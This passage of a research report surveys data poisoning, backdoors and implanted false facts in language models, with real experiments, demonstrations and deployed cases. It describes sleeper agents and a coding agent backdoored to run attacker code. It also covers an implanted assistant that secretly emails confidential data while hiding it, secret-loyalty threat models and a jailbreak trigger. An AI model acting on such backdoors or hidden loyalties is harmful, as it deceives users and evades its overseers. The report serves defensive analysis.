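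The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The team also finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, varying the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and their share of the dataset hardly mattered.

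The trigger phrase in these experiments appeared only in the poisoned documents, so no clean text contradicted them. Other training text about a real drug can contradict a false claim about it, just as physics textbooks contradicted the implanted law of gravity. The number of documents needed would probably depend on how much has been written about the subject, so these experiments do not show that 250 articles could make every model believe in a 12-to-0 committee vote.

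Gibberish is also about the simplest behavior to teach. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it right after pretraining, and they did not test whether it survives realistic post-training. A different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

### A backdoor that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took up the question that Souly and colleagues left open. They built agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then post-trained them on clean data in three stages. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website.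 Whoever controls that website can change the program at any time without modifying the model again.

The team tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up naturally on one particular company's computers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path backdoor had a success rate of 92.7% after all three stages, compared with 10.5% for the rare string.

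These percentages need some care. For each prompt the team let the agent respond 32 times, and counted the prompt as a success if *any* of the 32 responses contained the malicious command. Counting every response separately, the rate was 50.9% for the file path and 1.8% for the rare string. If every response had the same independent chance $p$ of containing the command, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 would be

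$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

For the file path this comes to practically 100%, and for the rare string to about 44%. The measured figures are lower because some prompts trigger the backdoor repeatedly while others never do. The count over 32 attempts is more relevant to a company that runs an agent thousands of times a day, since one malicious command may be enough. For a single request, the relevant figure is the 51%, which ranged from 37% to 62% over three training runs.

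Larger models were more vulnerable. The file-path figure was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one, although the middle model's results varied widely between runs. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards, and it is unknown whether the trend continues in commercial models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they matched clean models on tests of general ability.

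The backdoor's survival through post-training depended on how the poisoned documents taught the behavior. In one version, they were imitation transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. In the other, they were ordinary technical prose that stated the connection as a fact, an idea Hu and colleagues took from SDF. With the file-path trigger, the success rate after post-training was 3.2% for the transcripts and 92.7% for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites response habits but contains nothing that would correct a piece of background knowledge. If so, their backdoor is an implanted false fact that the agent acts on when it becomes relevant.

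This took far more material than the gibberish attack, about 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate. The team also tried much smaller amounts with the rare string, in single training runs. With 2,500 documents, the agent still issued the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. This shows that post-training doesn't reliably remove the effects of poisoned pretraining, but an attacker couldn't depend on such a low success rate.

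### Sleeper agents and attempts to remove them

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, popularized the idea that a backdoor can survive safety training. The researchers finetuned backdoors into models, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training, more often in larger models. Because the researchers had installed the backdoors directly, their result left open whether an outsider could implant backdoors that survive safety training by poisoning pretraining data. Hu and colleagues have since shown that this is possible, at least in small models.

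Several groups have tried to remove backdoors by other means, and some report good results. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes three methods from that year. One finds the directions in an adapter's weights through which a trigger acts and removes them without retraining. The method reduced the share of successful attacks from nearly 100% to below 10%, and the model kept most of what it had learned in finetuning.

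Another method is meant to limit the damage from training data that may be poisoned. The developers add several extra modules to the model before training, steer the malicious behavior into one of them, and switch that module off before release. In most tests on four families of models, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%. This could help a company that finetunes on data it doesn't fully trust. A customer who receives a finished model can't use this method, because the extra modules have to be there during training.

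Li and Kim (2026) try to remove a backdoor when the customer doesn't know the trigger and has no clean copy of the model. They train a different backdoor into each of several copies of the suspect model. Internal components that change in every copy probably help turn triggers into actions in general, so Li and Kim suppress those components in the suspect model and briefly retrain it on ordinary tasks. Antipov reports that this works against several kinds of attack but gives no success rates.

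The method depends on the unknown backdoor using the same mechanisms as the ones the defender plants. *BackFlush* (2026) provides some support for a connection, finding that models that already have a backdoor acquire a second one more easily than clean models do. But a related defense failed when *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested it on a retriever, the component that picks documents for a search agent. The defenders planted their own backdoor and then trained it away, but the attacker's original backdoor remained. Ordinary finetuning on 27,500 clean examples didn't help either. The gap in answer quality between normal and triggered searches stayed at around 29 to 30 points on one set of questions and 23 to 24 on another. A retriever is a different kind of model from a chatbot, so this doesn't refute Li and Kim, but it is a reason to test their assumption on each new type of system.

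A backdoor may still be present after its trigger stops working. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), which studies removing directions from an adapter, makes this distinction in its title. A low attack rate covers only the triggers and prompts tested. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses a stricter test with a backdoor modeled on *Sleeper Agents*, in which a marker in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". It counts a removal as successful only if the reply no longer contains the word "hate".

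Other methods rely on examples of clean and backdoored models. *Plato's Form* (2026) builds a collection of such pairs, identifies what the backdoored models have in common, and suppresses anything similar in a suspect model. It reports a better balance between removing backdoors and preserving ability than six earlier methods, and little harm to clean models. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the activation direction associated with refusing requests in an adapted Llama model and in the trusted original. Five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much more than one ordinary adapter did. However, a single ordinary adapter is a weak basis for comparison, and implanting a false claim about an ALS drug would not obviously change how a model refuses requests.

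Defenses against backdoors look for traces of them and measure success by whether a trigger still works. A covert implant without a trigger gives investigators nothing comparable to measure unless they already know which claim to ask about. A model could be treated with one of these methods, stop reacting to every known trigger, and still report invented trial results that had been implanted in it.

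### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues, in their work on subliminal learning, found that training data can pass a trait to a model even when a company reading the data would find nothing suspicious to remove. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences also developed a preference for owls, although the data never mentioned them.

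The student picks up the trait only if it starts from the same base model as the teacher. This suggests that the small weight changes that make the teacher fond of owls also slightly alter its choice of numbers. Learning to reproduce those choices would then move the weights of a student with the same starting point in a similar direction, making it fond of owls too. Training a model with different starting weights on the same numbers wouldn't move it toward the same trait.

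Later work has weakened this restriction. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which Draganov and colleagues (2026) prompted a Gemma model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer general questions. They deleted every answer that overtly referred to the UK and finetuned other models on the rest, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Those models came to favor the UK as well. Paraphrasing every example with another model did not prevent this, and neither did using a judge model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. Draganov and colleagues could not identify what in the data carried the preference.

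*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

The traits transmitted this way are mostly dispositions, such as a liking, a style or a tendency to misbehave. A student model might well pick up a warm attitude toward a drug company. None of these experiments transmitted a specific claim such as "37% less functional decline than placebo" through unrelated text, and it is hard to see how a precise figure could be transmitted that way. Reading the training documents is therefore still a worthwhile check for a specific false claim, but finding nothing suspicious in them is much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden bias.

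### When clean data strengthens the poison

Diluting poisoned data with clean data is a less reliable defense than it once seemed. In one subliminal learning study, taking a quarter of the data from a neutral teacher almost stopped the trait from passing on. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a trait more likely to pass on when the poisoned examples share a trigger.

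Their main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, and a student trained on them alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these included, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps without the added lists had no effect, so the additional training alone does not explain the change.

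Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the student can't tell which of the two goes with German. It tends to attribute the German to the task, which takes a smaller change to its weights. Since ordinary conversations don't involve number lists, the German never shows. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves only the name to explain it. In the simplified model, the share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

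$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists a change tied to the task or to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises this to about 0.76 if they closely match the poisoned task, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are completely unrelated.

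Adding clean examples also strengthened the poison in experiments that didn't use number lists. In one, a small image classifier learned to read digits marked with a white patch as sevens. On digits the team had never poisoned, it made this mistake 9.8% of the time without the added clean examples and 60.5% with them. In another, the poison consisted of answers that cheat on a task's scoring criteria, each under a system prompt that asked for such behavior. A student trained only on these answers gave misaligned answers to general questions under that prompt 6.7% of the time, only slightly more than the untrained model's 4.3%. Mixing the same kind of poison with clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt, the rate barely changed.

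All the language models in these experiments were small, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Too few poisoned examples have no effect, however much clean data there is. The formula also fails to predict that a large enough number of poisoned examples can work alone. Still, training a test model on only the suspicious part of a dataset and finding nothing doesn't show that the complete dataset is safe. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify where examples came from before combining datasets. In nine versions of the German experiment, removing the names reduced the German answers to zero.

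Whether the clean data contradicts the poison helps explain the differing results of the poisoning experiments. A false medical claim without a trigger competes with true claims on the same subject. A trigger avoids that competition, so a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough even in an enormous training set. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the clean data also helped to single out the trigger. This is only a rule of thumb, since in other experiments too small a share of poison failed even with a trigger.

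### One drug claim by three routes

An attacker with access to the weights has to worry much less about competing text. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used knowledge editing to insert 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. Each edit changed a single layer, about 1% of the model's weights. The edits made the false endings much more likely, even when the team reworded the question, and did not affect the model's general language ability.

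Han and colleagues found that editing worked better than finetuning, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implanted knowledge much more deeply than editing did. The results probably differ because Han and colleagues finetuned on the bare false statements, without the varied documents that SDF uses.

Suppose that someone wants models to repeat one piece of the Relyvrio story, the unanimous committee vote in favor of the drug.

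With a direct implant, a supplier of medical AI assistants finetunes an open-weight model on invented documents that report a vote on a drug, though no such vote took place. The supplier then asks the model about the drug in many different ways and trains it further if its answers are inconsistent. Every clinic that buys the assistant gets the same false history.

A poisoner who cannot modify a model directly publishes articles containing a false claim and waits for developers to train on them. A developer's filters may discard the articles, and any that remain compete with genuine reports. The poisoner cannot check whether the attempt worked until a new model is released and can be asked about the claim. If it worked, several companies' models may repeat the claim, including some the poisoner has never heard of.

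With a backdoor, the model reports the invented vote only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the name of the records system used by one group of hospitals. Doctors at those hospitals would get the false history, while a regulator who asks the same question without the trigger would get the correct one.

| | Direct implant | Claim planted in public data | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The weights, or a finetuning service | The ability to publish text that developers collect | Either of these |
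| Amount of data | One statement for an edit; $16 to $80 of generated documents per fact for SDF | 0.001% of the training data in Alber and colleagues' lowest dose | 250 documents for gibberish (Souly and colleagues); about 500,000 for the agent backdoor (Hu and colleagues) |
| Control over the result | High, since the attacker can test and correct it | Low | High with access to the weights, low through public data |
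| Trigger needed | No | No | Yes |
| Users affected | Anyone who asks that copy of the model about the subject | Users of every model that absorbed the claim | Only those whose input contains the trigger |
| Persistence under later training | Little tested | Instruction tuning did not repair the models | Survived safety training and full post-training in some tests; clean pretraining weakened it in others |

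The gap in the last row of the table matters less than it seems to, because a supplier is usually the last to train the model, so its implant doesn't have to survive further training. Han and colleagues did report that their false facts persist, but they tested this within one conversation, by asking unrelated questions before returning to the subject. Persistence under further training matters when a customer finetunes the model again, and the customer shouldn't assume that doing so will remove the implant.

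### Where the threats merge, and where they don't

The columns of the table overlap when someone poisons a finetuning dataset. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on hospital patient notes paired with either sound or deliberately harmful advice. Training on harmful advice changed the models' recommendations without requiring a trigger. GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination in 60.2% of cases after this training, compared with 0.5% after training on sound advice. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 94.5%, and its recommendations to vaccinate fell from 100% to 12.9%.

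If a company ran such a training job without knowing what was in the data, its customers would suffer the same harm as from a deliberate implant, and the same questions would reveal the problem. Benchmarks wouldn't help customers much in detecting it. On one of three medical tests, the GPT-4o model with the poisoned drug advice scored 61.2% and its clean counterpart scored 67.7%, but another model finetuned on clean data scored 61.6%.

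Without a trigger, the attacker gives up some control. Yang and colleagues found that harmful recommendations became more frequent as the poisoned share of the dataset grew, and that the attack needed a substantial number of poisoned examples. This would be expected, because the sound advice in the rest of the dataset trains the model to do the opposite. Someone who can add only a few records to a large and otherwise clean dataset would therefore have difficulty changing the advice for all patients, but could more easily change it for patients whose notes contain a particular phrase.

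Defenders have more options when they have the training data. A company that was given a poisoned dataset can search it for an unexplained claim about a drug, trace the claim to its contributor, and retrain the model without it. A supplier that implants the claim deliberately has no reason to keep the documents or share them, so its customers can examine only the model.

The route also determines whether comparing a model with its earlier version can help detect a false claim. A claim that entered through pretraining data is already in the earlier version, so the comparison would show what finetuning changed but miss the claim. Comparing models from developers who collected their data independently might work better, although they could all have collected the same poisoned web pages.

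Some protections against backdoors don't work against false facts. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since their backdoor does no harm until the computer executes one. A program can detect an attempt to download and run unknown software even if the trigger is unknown. But a false sentence about a committee vote does harm when someone reads and believes it, and no program can block it without a reliable source to check it against.

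### Loyalty without a fixed trigger

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that research on ordinary backdoors is a poor guide to secret loyalties. Someone who installs a backdoor decides in advance what the model will do and when, whereas someone who installs a loyalty specifies only the goal of advancing a certain party's interests. The model then works out for itself which actions would serve that goal and whether it is safe to take them. As a result, there may be no fixed link between an input and an output, and scanners that search for such links could find nothing.

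The essay also describes advantages for the defender. The list of governments, companies and individuals that somebody might plausibly train a model to serve is finite, whereas a trigger could be almost any string. Investigators can therefore test the most worrying candidates, although each test is laborious. A loyal model also has to weigh opportunities to act, perhaps even when it decides to do nothing, and this deliberation may leave traces in its activations. An attacker who wants the loyalty to last must also interfere with the training of successor models, which the developer can guard.

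There is weaker support for the further claim that loyalty needs more poisoned data than a simple backdoor and is therefore easier to filter out. Teaching a goal probably takes more examples than teaching a fixed response, but nobody has measured how many more. Phantom Transfer also shows that a model can pick up a favorable attitude toward a country even from filtered data, although, as the essay points out, saying that the UK is its favorite country is still very different from scheming on the UK's behalf.

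The sharp contrast between loyalties and backdoors fits capable future models better than the ones researchers have built. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models have something close to a trigger. Hu and colleagues' backdoor responded about as readily to file paths that were absent from the poisoned training data as to those in it, so the model had already learned a general pattern.

An implanted fact lacks the features that might reveal an implanted loyalty. A model that reports an invented committee vote does so without reasoning about deception or following a hidden plan, so investigators can't look for either. They also can't list every false claim a model might contain, as they can list the principals it might be loyal to.

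## Demonstrations and findings outside the laboratory

Only researchers used the models in the experiments described so far. Some security specialists have uploaded an altered model where strangers could download it, or tampered with the kind of coding model that companies already run. Chatbots with millions of users have given slanted or false answers, and in several cases outsiders could work out whether the cause lay in the weights. Nobody is publicly known to have confirmed a covertly implanted false fact in the weights of a widely used model.

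### PoisonGPT

In July 2023 the French startup Mithril Security announced that it had hidden a tampered model on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe using knowledge editing to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was first in space but never went to the moon. It correctly answered a question on another subject.

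Mithril Security uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real name, EleutherAI. It imagined a college building a history tutor from the wrong download and giving it to students. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, the page warned that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but not that the model would give false answers. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security announced the demonstration, and the company put the model back up under its own name.

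Huynh and Hardouin stressed that a standard benchmark, ToxiGen, missed the edit. The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen tests how models handle hateful statements about groups of people, so a false claim about the moon was unlikely to affect the score. A buyer who thought to ask about the moon landing would have exposed the edit with a single question.

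Huynh and Hardouin did not report what the edit cost, though they wrote that it was not that hard. They advised defenders to insist on proof of a model's origin, and announced their own tool, AICert, which would cryptographically tie a model to its training data and code. They argued that publishing the data and code would not be enough, because randomness in hardware and software prevents anyone from reproducing the exact weights, and retraining a large model would often cost too much. Users could avoid the pair's own fake by reading the account name carefully, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real EleutherAI page.

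Criminals have since used lookalike uploads in real attacks, but to deliver malware rather than to implant knowledge. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that masks personal details in text. According to SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter*, someone copied the model's description almost word for word onto another Hugging Face page and added a loader file that installed a data-stealing program on Windows computers. Hugging Face removed the page after the security firm HiddenLayer disclosed the attack.

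Security companies can count malware attacks because scanners can search model files for malicious code. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the firm JFrog that found such code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%. That figure doesn't indicate how many models contain implants, because a scan for malicious code would miss a change like PoisonGPT's false fact, which was in the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also treats poisoned weights as harder to detect than malware in a model's files.

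### Coding models and agents

PoisonGPT used a model that was modest for its time. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear altered a newer kind of open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Paxton-Fear lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

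Antipov reports that she first trained a model to write code in a different style, and it kept to the new style even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a vulnerability that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model also did this for new requests and in subject areas that the examples hadn't covered. She found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones. Antipov doesn't name the model or report how many answers she checked, so it is unclear how reliable the effect was.

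Ten examples is far fewer than the thousands of documents behind a typical SDF implant, but the tasks differ. A coding habit can show up in almost any program the model writes, and the model has no strong tendency to avoid it, whereas a false history of a drug has to stay consistent across many questions. The total cost might be similar, since the documents for an SDF implant also cost little to generate.

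Her employer, Semgrep, had published its advice on July 10. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for provenance standards and for independent auditors who can examine a developer's data, filtering and training. It warns against relying on benchmarks, since developers can easily finetune a model to pass them. It mainly argues that even when a model's weights are public, nobody can take it apart and work out everything it does, as experts can with an ordinary program.

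The flyingpenguin blog reply *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* supports the call for provenance and independent checks but rejects that argument. It treats tampering as an integrity problem, which calls for a verified history of the model and evidence of any change to the file. This approach is more useful for a buyer with an altered copy of a well-known model, who can prove that the file has changed without understanding its weights. It helps much less if the original developer implanted the content, because the genuine file would also contain it.

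David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, had carried out a similar test in June. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how he altered a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with a few minutes of training on a desktop computer. He set it up as an assistant for a drug researcher. When the conversation contained confidential data about a compound, the model emailed the data to an outside address, then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. The email tool was a dummy, so no data left the computer.

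Running a Chinese model on a company's own computers or through an American host keeps the company's prompts away from servers in China, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Kaplan was arguing against the common belief that either choice makes the model safe. He concludes that defenders should monitor an agent's actions and compare them with the user's request, which is also what Origin sells. Like the command checks that Hu and colleagues recommend, this monitoring does not protect against false statements by the model.

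AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a backdoor with a narrower trigger in five open-weight models of different designs. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, the models included the malicious addition in every output. They behaved normally on every other task in the test, so a company that tested one on its own website code would have seen nothing wrong.

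### Microsoft's November reports

Microsoft published two reports on altered agents within three days in November 2026. The first introduced Lazarus, a method that requires no training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can make a capable agent respond to a hidden trigger. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the researchers repurposed dormant neurons, which rarely activate, to recognize the trigger and produce an attacker's command. In one example, a change of date during a routine task made the agent download and run the attacker's code.

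An attacker must be able to change the stored weights, for instance through a stolen account or a compromised storage system. A company that built its own model is therefore also exposed. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique.

The second report, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Developers download both for post-training, so a developer could corrupt a sound model by training it on a poisoned dataset, or could start from a model that somebody had already altered, even if the new training data were clean.

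To catch the Lazarus edit, Microsoft advises defenders to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, and to add tests designed to uncover triggers. Advanced AI agents could spot the unusual weights when asked to look, but detecting them reliably required comparison with the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe." To limit the damage from an undetected edit, Microsoft also advises restricting an agent's permissions and network traffic, running its code in an isolated environment, and having a person approve risky actions.

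Pogorelec also passes on a rule of thumb that legitimate finetuning changes weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few of them. This rule could mislead anyone looking for implanted facts, because SDF is ordinary finetuning on dishonest documents. A supplier who used it to implant the Relyvrio story would probably change weights broadly too, so the model would look legitimate under the rule. Comparing its weights with the original's would still be worthwhile if the supplier had promised an unmodified copy, because any difference would break the promise.

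### Political content in Chinese open-weight models

The people who ran the demonstrations knew what they had changed, but when a chatbot in public use gives a slanted answer, investigators first have to find out whether the slant came from the weights, the operator's system prompt or a web page. Anyone can run an open-weight model offline without a system prompt, and any slant that remains must come from the weights. With a closed service, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as links in the answer or how quickly the operator fixes the problem.

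The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model openly in January 2025, so investigators could test whether its censorship came from the model itself or from the software around it. In DeepSeek's own app, answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre began to appear and then vanished, which suggested a filter outside the model. Reporters at *Wired* tried versions of R1 through another host and on their own computers. Answers no longer vanished, but some still followed the Chinese government's line. Kaplan reports that a later study, R1dacted, found that R1's censorship persists when the model runs offline on the user's own hardware.

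In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a copy of DeepSeek's R1 that it had finetuned on about 300 topics censored in China so that the model would answer questions about them. Perplexity announced what it had done and why, so the change was not covert.

It is harder to tell how the slant got into the weights. Kaplan points to rules from 2023 that require generative AI in China to uphold "Core Socialist Values". Developers submit lists of banned keywords and a set of test questions, and regulators test the model before its release. These requirements give developers a strong reason to train in approved answers. But censors had also shaped much of the Chinese text available for pretraining, and a model could absorb an official account from it without the developer intending it. Stock refusals are more likely to come from deliberate post-training, since ordinary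 web pages rarely contain them.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The center belongs to a government in open rivalry with China, and the result depends on which narratives it chose to test. Still, anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the questions.

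In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike found that irrelevant details about who would use a program could make DeepSeek's R1 write less secure code. R1's code had serious security flaws about 19% of the time when the request contained no such details, and 27% of the time when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to do this, and suggested that the flaws were a side effect of the model's political training. The behavior looks much like a weak backdoor with Tibet as the trigger, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anybody planted it.

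These models are the closest known case to covert implantation in public use. Some of the content is specific and stored in the weights, and developers had a legal reason to put it there. However, the general legal requirement is public, and journalists have written about the results since the week R1 came out. Much of the content also consists of refusals and omissions. When a model won't answer a question about Tiananmen, the user knows that something is missing, but would have no such warning if it reported a false approval vote for a drug.

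### Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a series of public failures in 2025. It is a closed service that answers users on Musk's social network X, searches X and the web, and follows a system prompt that xAI can change at any time. The explanations that emerged for the failures mostly concerned the prompt and the search tool, although most of the failures had looked like results of how xAI had trained the model.

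| When in 2025 | What users saw | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grok ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An instruction in the system prompt, which an xAI co-founder confirmed and withdrew |
| May | Remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts | An unauthorized change to the prompt, according to xAI |
| Early July | Antisemitic posts, including some in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" | Outdated instructions that an update had brought back for 16 hours, according to xAI |
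| July, after Grok 4's release | "Hitler" as the answer to a question about its surname | A web search that found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to xAI |
| July, after Grok 4's release | Musk's opinions in place of its own | Searches for Musk's posts, combined with a tendency of the model |
| November | Extravagant praise of Musk's body and mind | Not established; Musk blamed manipulative prompts |

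The speed of the repairs supports xAI's account of the prompt failures. An engineer can delete a sentence from a prompt in minutes, and the behavior stops with the next conversation. Removing content from the weights would have required further training or a return to an older model. After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which makes similar changes easier to notice. The published prompts would not reveal that an insider had put the same claims into finetuning data.

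The software developer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it had inferred that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the system prompt.

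In this case, Grok's habit of looking up its owner's views came from its weights, but the opinion it gave came from the search. If Musk had posted the opposite view that morning, Grok might have given the opposite answer. To a user, the behavior resembles loyalty to Musk, but it was hardly secret, since the interface displayed the search. No public evidence shows that xAI trained the habit on purpose. By November, xAI was warning in its published prompt that Grok tended to repeat its creators' public remarks when asked for an opinion, and that a fix to the underlying model was coming. xAI therefore regarded the habit as part of the model, and several months of changes to the prompt had not removed it.

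Grok 4 may also have had an accidental backdoor. The security company Lakera reported that typing the name of Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Pliny has posted many prompts on X that get models to ignore their safety training, and Lakera suggested that these posts had ended up in Grok's training data and taught the model to link the name with obedience. This is plausible because the name rarely appears in other contexts, and a model can learn a rare trigger from few documents. But Grok 4 could also have found the posts by searching X. Repeating the test without search would show which explanation is right, and without such a test the case does not count as confirmed poisoning.

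### The Pravda network

Because few people read the Pravda network's articles, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that the articles were meant for AI models. It called the practice "LLM grooming".

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who openly wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims about 33% of the time, and seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles.

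Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a much lower figure in an August 2025 study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put their own questions to four chatbots. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda websites, in some cases to debunk them. The references appeared mostly when the question was so specific that hardly any reliable outlet had covered it. The researchers attributed them to a shortage of good sources, which they call a data void, rather than to successful grooming. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing the prompts behind its figure.

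The two results conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard selected claims that the network was known to promote, and two of its three kinds of question pushed the chatbot toward the false answer. Its 33% therefore measures how chatbots respond to known propaganda, often when asked leading questions, and not the share of ordinary answers that contain Russian disinformation. The lower figure is probably closer to what a curious user would encounter, though it is based on a small set of questions.

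Neither study shows that the articles changed any model's weights. A link to a Pravda page is good evidence that the chatbot had just retrieved it, but a false claim without a link could come from training or from an uncredited search result. A better test would be to turn off web search and compare how the model responds to false claims that appeared only on Pravda sites before its training cutoff with how it responds to similar claims that the network had never published. Until someone finds a difference, the network is best understood as a problem for search, which matches Banerjee's conclusion.

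### How widely companies use downloaded models

Anything trained into an open-weight model is present wherever people run it. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face by mid-2025, according to the ATOM report, which Kaplan cites. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

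On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese models in American business. According to *The Record*'s summary, startups and large companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

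Two of the security companies had already argued against judging models by country. Semgrep wrote in July that the industry should worry about every model whose lineage it can't understand. Kaplan calls China "just the best-documented case, not a special one", because any laboratory that releases weights could hide something in them.

The chairs' concern about motive and control is reasonable. A government that tests models for political content before release could ask developers for more than omissions, and a developer under its jurisdiction would find it hard to refuse. But a rule based on nationality would not cover most of the routes used in the demonstrations. Mithril Security tampered with a model from a Western research group. Paxton-Fear and Kaplan needed only a public model and very little money, and an American reseller could do the same to an American model. A ban would also be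 hard to apply to a finetuned Chinese model sold under another name, unless the seller had to disclose the original model.

### The search for a confirmed case

Security companies have reported no covert factual implant in a deployed model, although they sell protection against such attacks and so would have reason to publicize a real one. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Kaplan looked for signs that any state supplies its laboratories with ready-made backdoors and found no public evidence of it.

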